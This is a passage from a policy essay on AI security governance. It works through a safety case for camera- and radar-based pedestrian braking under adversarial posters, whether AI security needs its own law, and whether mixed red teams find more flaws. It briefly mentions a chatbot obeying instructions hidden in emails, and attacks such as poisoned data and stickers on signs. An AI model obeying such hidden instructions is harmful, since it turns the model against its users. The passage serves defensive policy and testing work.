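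Some entries in the public database could be too general to be useful. A warning that version 4 of a named chatbot obeys instructions hidden in emails would help, but a statement that an image classifier has adversarial examples would apply to nearly every classifier on the market. Musser and colleagues think the existing database system is broad enough for many AI flaws, but they don't expect it to be simple to use. The two groups disagree more sharply about criminal law, where Morshed and colleagues want clearer penalties and the workshop wanted no new offence.

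Morshed and colleagues call for a multidisciplinary approach. Their governance model includes developers, deployers, auditors and regulators, but not patients or drivers.

### An assurance case for automatic braking

The UN's automated-driving rules require a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. An assurance case extends that argument to security. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of a system that brakes for pedestrians. The team came from Swedish research institutes and engineering firms and relied partly on ISO 21448, which leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. Engineers can't complete such a case alone once it also has to cover attacks.

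Suppose that a carmaker wants to claim that its braking system is acceptably safe on city streets, even if somebody alters what the camera films. It needs to support at least four smaller claims:

1. The list of attacks covers those that somebody might plausibly carry out.
2. Under those attacks, the car rarely misses a pedestrian and rarely brakes for nothing.
3. The remaining failures are acceptable.
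4. The maker will notice new attacks and respond to them.

Engineers can prove the second claim by testing. The third is where the disagreement starts, as an example with invented numbers shows.

In one of the maker's two designs, the camera alone can trigger the brakes. In the other, the radar has to confirm what the camera sees. A million cars have the system, and each year their drivers fail to brake for 1,000 pedestrians. The camera-only design saves 90% of them and the two-sensor design saves 85%, because the radar sometimes misses a person standing beside a parked van. Cars with the two-sensor design would therefore hit 50 more people a year.

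On the other hand, a poster that the camera takes for a pedestrian can't fool the radar. If each such poster makes 100 camera-only cars brake hard before someone removes it, and one in 50 of those cars gets hit from behind, each poster causes two collisions. Counting all collisions equally, the two-sensor design is better only if there are more than 25 posters a year, or more than 250 if hitting a pedestrian is ten times as bad as hitting a car.

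| Who | What they contribute | What they may quarrel about |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The 90% and the 85%, and any better design | Wants a fixed list of attacks, so that testing can end |
| Security analyst | What the attacker knows, and how many posters to expect | Keeps finding attacks to add |
| Affected public, with an ethicist's help | Whether a pedestrian collision counts ten times as much as a rear-end one, or twice | May reject the design that car buyers prefer |
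| Lawyer | Which rules apply, which records to keep, and what to disclose | May want fewer threats in writing |
| Regulator | The minimum attacker, and whether the car may go on sale | Asks for details that the maker wants to keep secret |

Nobody has documented a malicious poster on a public road, so the analyst can't estimate the number of posters from past records. The lack of cases seems to favour the camera-only design, but posters are cheap, and hundreds could go up within a week if someone publishes a pattern that works. The analyst can reasonably argue for the more cautious assumption, while the engineer points out that the 50 extra pedestrians are nearly certain.

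Pedestrians and car buyers also have different interests. The two-sensor design protects people inside the car from sudden braking but increases the risk to people outside, who did not choose the car and have no say in its design. An ethicist can make this trade-off explicit and check that nobody has hidden it in a technical setting, but has no better right than anyone else to decide how much weight each group's safety gets. A regulator could put the question to a panel that includes pedestrians and drivers.

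The workshop's advice to consult bias researchers applies here too. Suppose adversarial training lowers the model's detection rate for wheelchair users by ten percentage points. If they make up 1% of the test images, the overall score falls by only a tenth of a point, and an engineer watching the average will probably not notice. A bias researcher would ask for the detection rate for each group.

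The lawyer worries that a written list of threats can become evidence against the company. A regulator can counter this by refusing any application that omits any threat on a minimum list, as UN Regulation No. 155 already does for ordinary hacking. The company then has a stronger reason to list the threat than to omit it.

Early discussion can also prevent some disagreements. If the engineers learn about the posters before they finish the design, they can make the car brake gently when only the camera sees a pedestrian and hard when the radar agrees. That would keep much of the benefit of both designs. Once a million cars have left the factory, the maker can do this only if an update can change how they brake.

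### Should AI security have its own rules?

Some of the strongest opposition to a separate set of rules comes from Dempsey, one of the workshop's authors. Dempsey argues against isolating AI security from the rest of cybersecurity, and doubts that anyone can say how an AI security law would differ from the growing body of cybersecurity law. Separate rules would also mean separate teams, but an attacker who wants to change a scan will try regardless of which team is responsible for the computer that stores it.

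*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 paper, supports this view from the testers' side. According to the paper, teams that attack AI systems for practice often test only the model, overlook easier ways to get the same result, and guess at threats without evidence about real attackers. Security teams have long experience working out what an opponent would do, so they would probably think of stopping a driverless taxi with traffic cones well before someone who measures pixel changes.

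Security standards for cars handle a sticker on a road sign badly because placing one does not involve breaking into a system. Musser and colleagues warn companies against simply leaving AI security to their existing security staff, because assessing a model takes different skills. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) sensibly argues that technical teams are best at finding flaws in the model, while the wider red-teaming exercise should also examine how the company develops its product, what it rewards and where people will use it.

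On balance, the case for a separate regime is weak. FDA reviewers can already ask about poisoned data under a cybersecurity statute that doesn't mention AI. Existing rules mostly lack a named list of attacks on models and a person responsible for the trade-offs, and regulators can add both without a new body of law.

#### Weak tests and small companies

A mandatory test can also make things worse if lawmakers choose it badly. As with Article 15(5), the law should specify the assumed attacker and let a standards body or regulator update the test. This works only if the updates are prompt, and NIST's profile and the EU's draft standard are not encouraging examples.

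The other worry is that testing costs more per copy for companies that sell few copies. If a test costs €50,000, a company that sells 10,000 copies of its software pays €5 a copy, and one that sells ten pays €5,000. In *Safeguarding AI*, an article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Fatima warns that excessive precaution would hinder innovation, but also thinks that start-ups are more exposed to these attacks because they depend on other people's data and may have weaker infrastructure. Exempting start-ups would therefore remove the test where it is most likely to find a weakness.

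Fatima would rather give small companies tailored support. The test beds the workshop wanted would do this, since a start-up could have its model tested at a public laboratory for little or nothing. Lawmakers could also make the duty depend on the harm a product can do, so that a two-person company would have to run the full test if it sold braking software but no test if it sold a photo-sorting app.

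#### Shared work and blurred responsibility

When five professions contribute to a decision, each can assume another has checked the difficult part. Carmakers already run this risk when the safety and security teams each believe the other is dealing with altered road signs. Outsiders can also lend a product credibility without changing it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that organisers can adjust the aims of a red-team exercise until it becomes "security theater". If a company need not act on every risk its testers find, a diverse panel may identify a flaw that nobody has a duty to fix.

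The objection applies to committees that only advise, but it is weaker when one named person is responsible for each decision and has to answer objections in writing. In the braking case, the security analyst would be responsible for the list of attacks, the engineer for the test results and an executive for the decision to sell. The file would record the pedestrians' objections and the reply. ETSI has done part of this by assigning a role to each principle, although those roles are mostly companies rather than people.

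### Do mixed teams find more?

There is little evidence that teams of engineers, ethicists and lawyers find more problems in AI systems than teams of engineers alone. No published experiment appears to have given both kinds of team the same system for the same number of hours and compared what they found.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups earlier red-teaming exercises by who took part: expert red-teamers, specialists in the subject (such as medicine) or paid members of the public. Most appear in only one group, but a 2025 exercise by Gehrmann and colleagues appears in both expert groups. These exercises may offer clues, but comparing them with each other would prove little because participants attacked different models under different instructions.

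*Security practices in AI development* argues that results depend heavily on who does the testing, and that a diverse team is more likely to find flaws that hurt some social groups more than others. This is plausible, but the argument is mostly about who is missing from testing teams. The paper reports that paid members of the public test for the easiest weaknesses, and that the expert testers come mostly from universities and AI companies.

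The general literature on ethics and AI doesn't fill the gap. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) recommends interdisciplinary ethics committees and outside audits, and discusses the serious failures of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. Neither case can show that a committee would have prevented the failure, and nobody attacked the grading algorithm.

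The experiments on cars and drones provide limited, indirect support for multidisciplinary work. Researchers who tested whole cars learned that some keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which changes which attacks work. RAND's team learned from a flight over the desert that its patches were too small to matter. In both cases, knowledge of the real setting overturned laboratory results. But that knowledge came from other kinds of engineers, so the experiments support mixing technical specialists more than adding ethicists or lawyers.

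An agency could test directly and inexpensively whether mixed teams find more flaws than teams of engineers alone. It could recruit 20 teams, half made up only of engineers and half that also include a clinician, a security analyst and a patient, and have independent judges score the flaws each team reported without knowing who was on it. The test would not show whether mixed teams make better decisions about which risks to accept. The case for asking patients and pedestrians about acceptable risk is that they are the ones who would be injured, and it doesn't depend on their skill at finding flaws.
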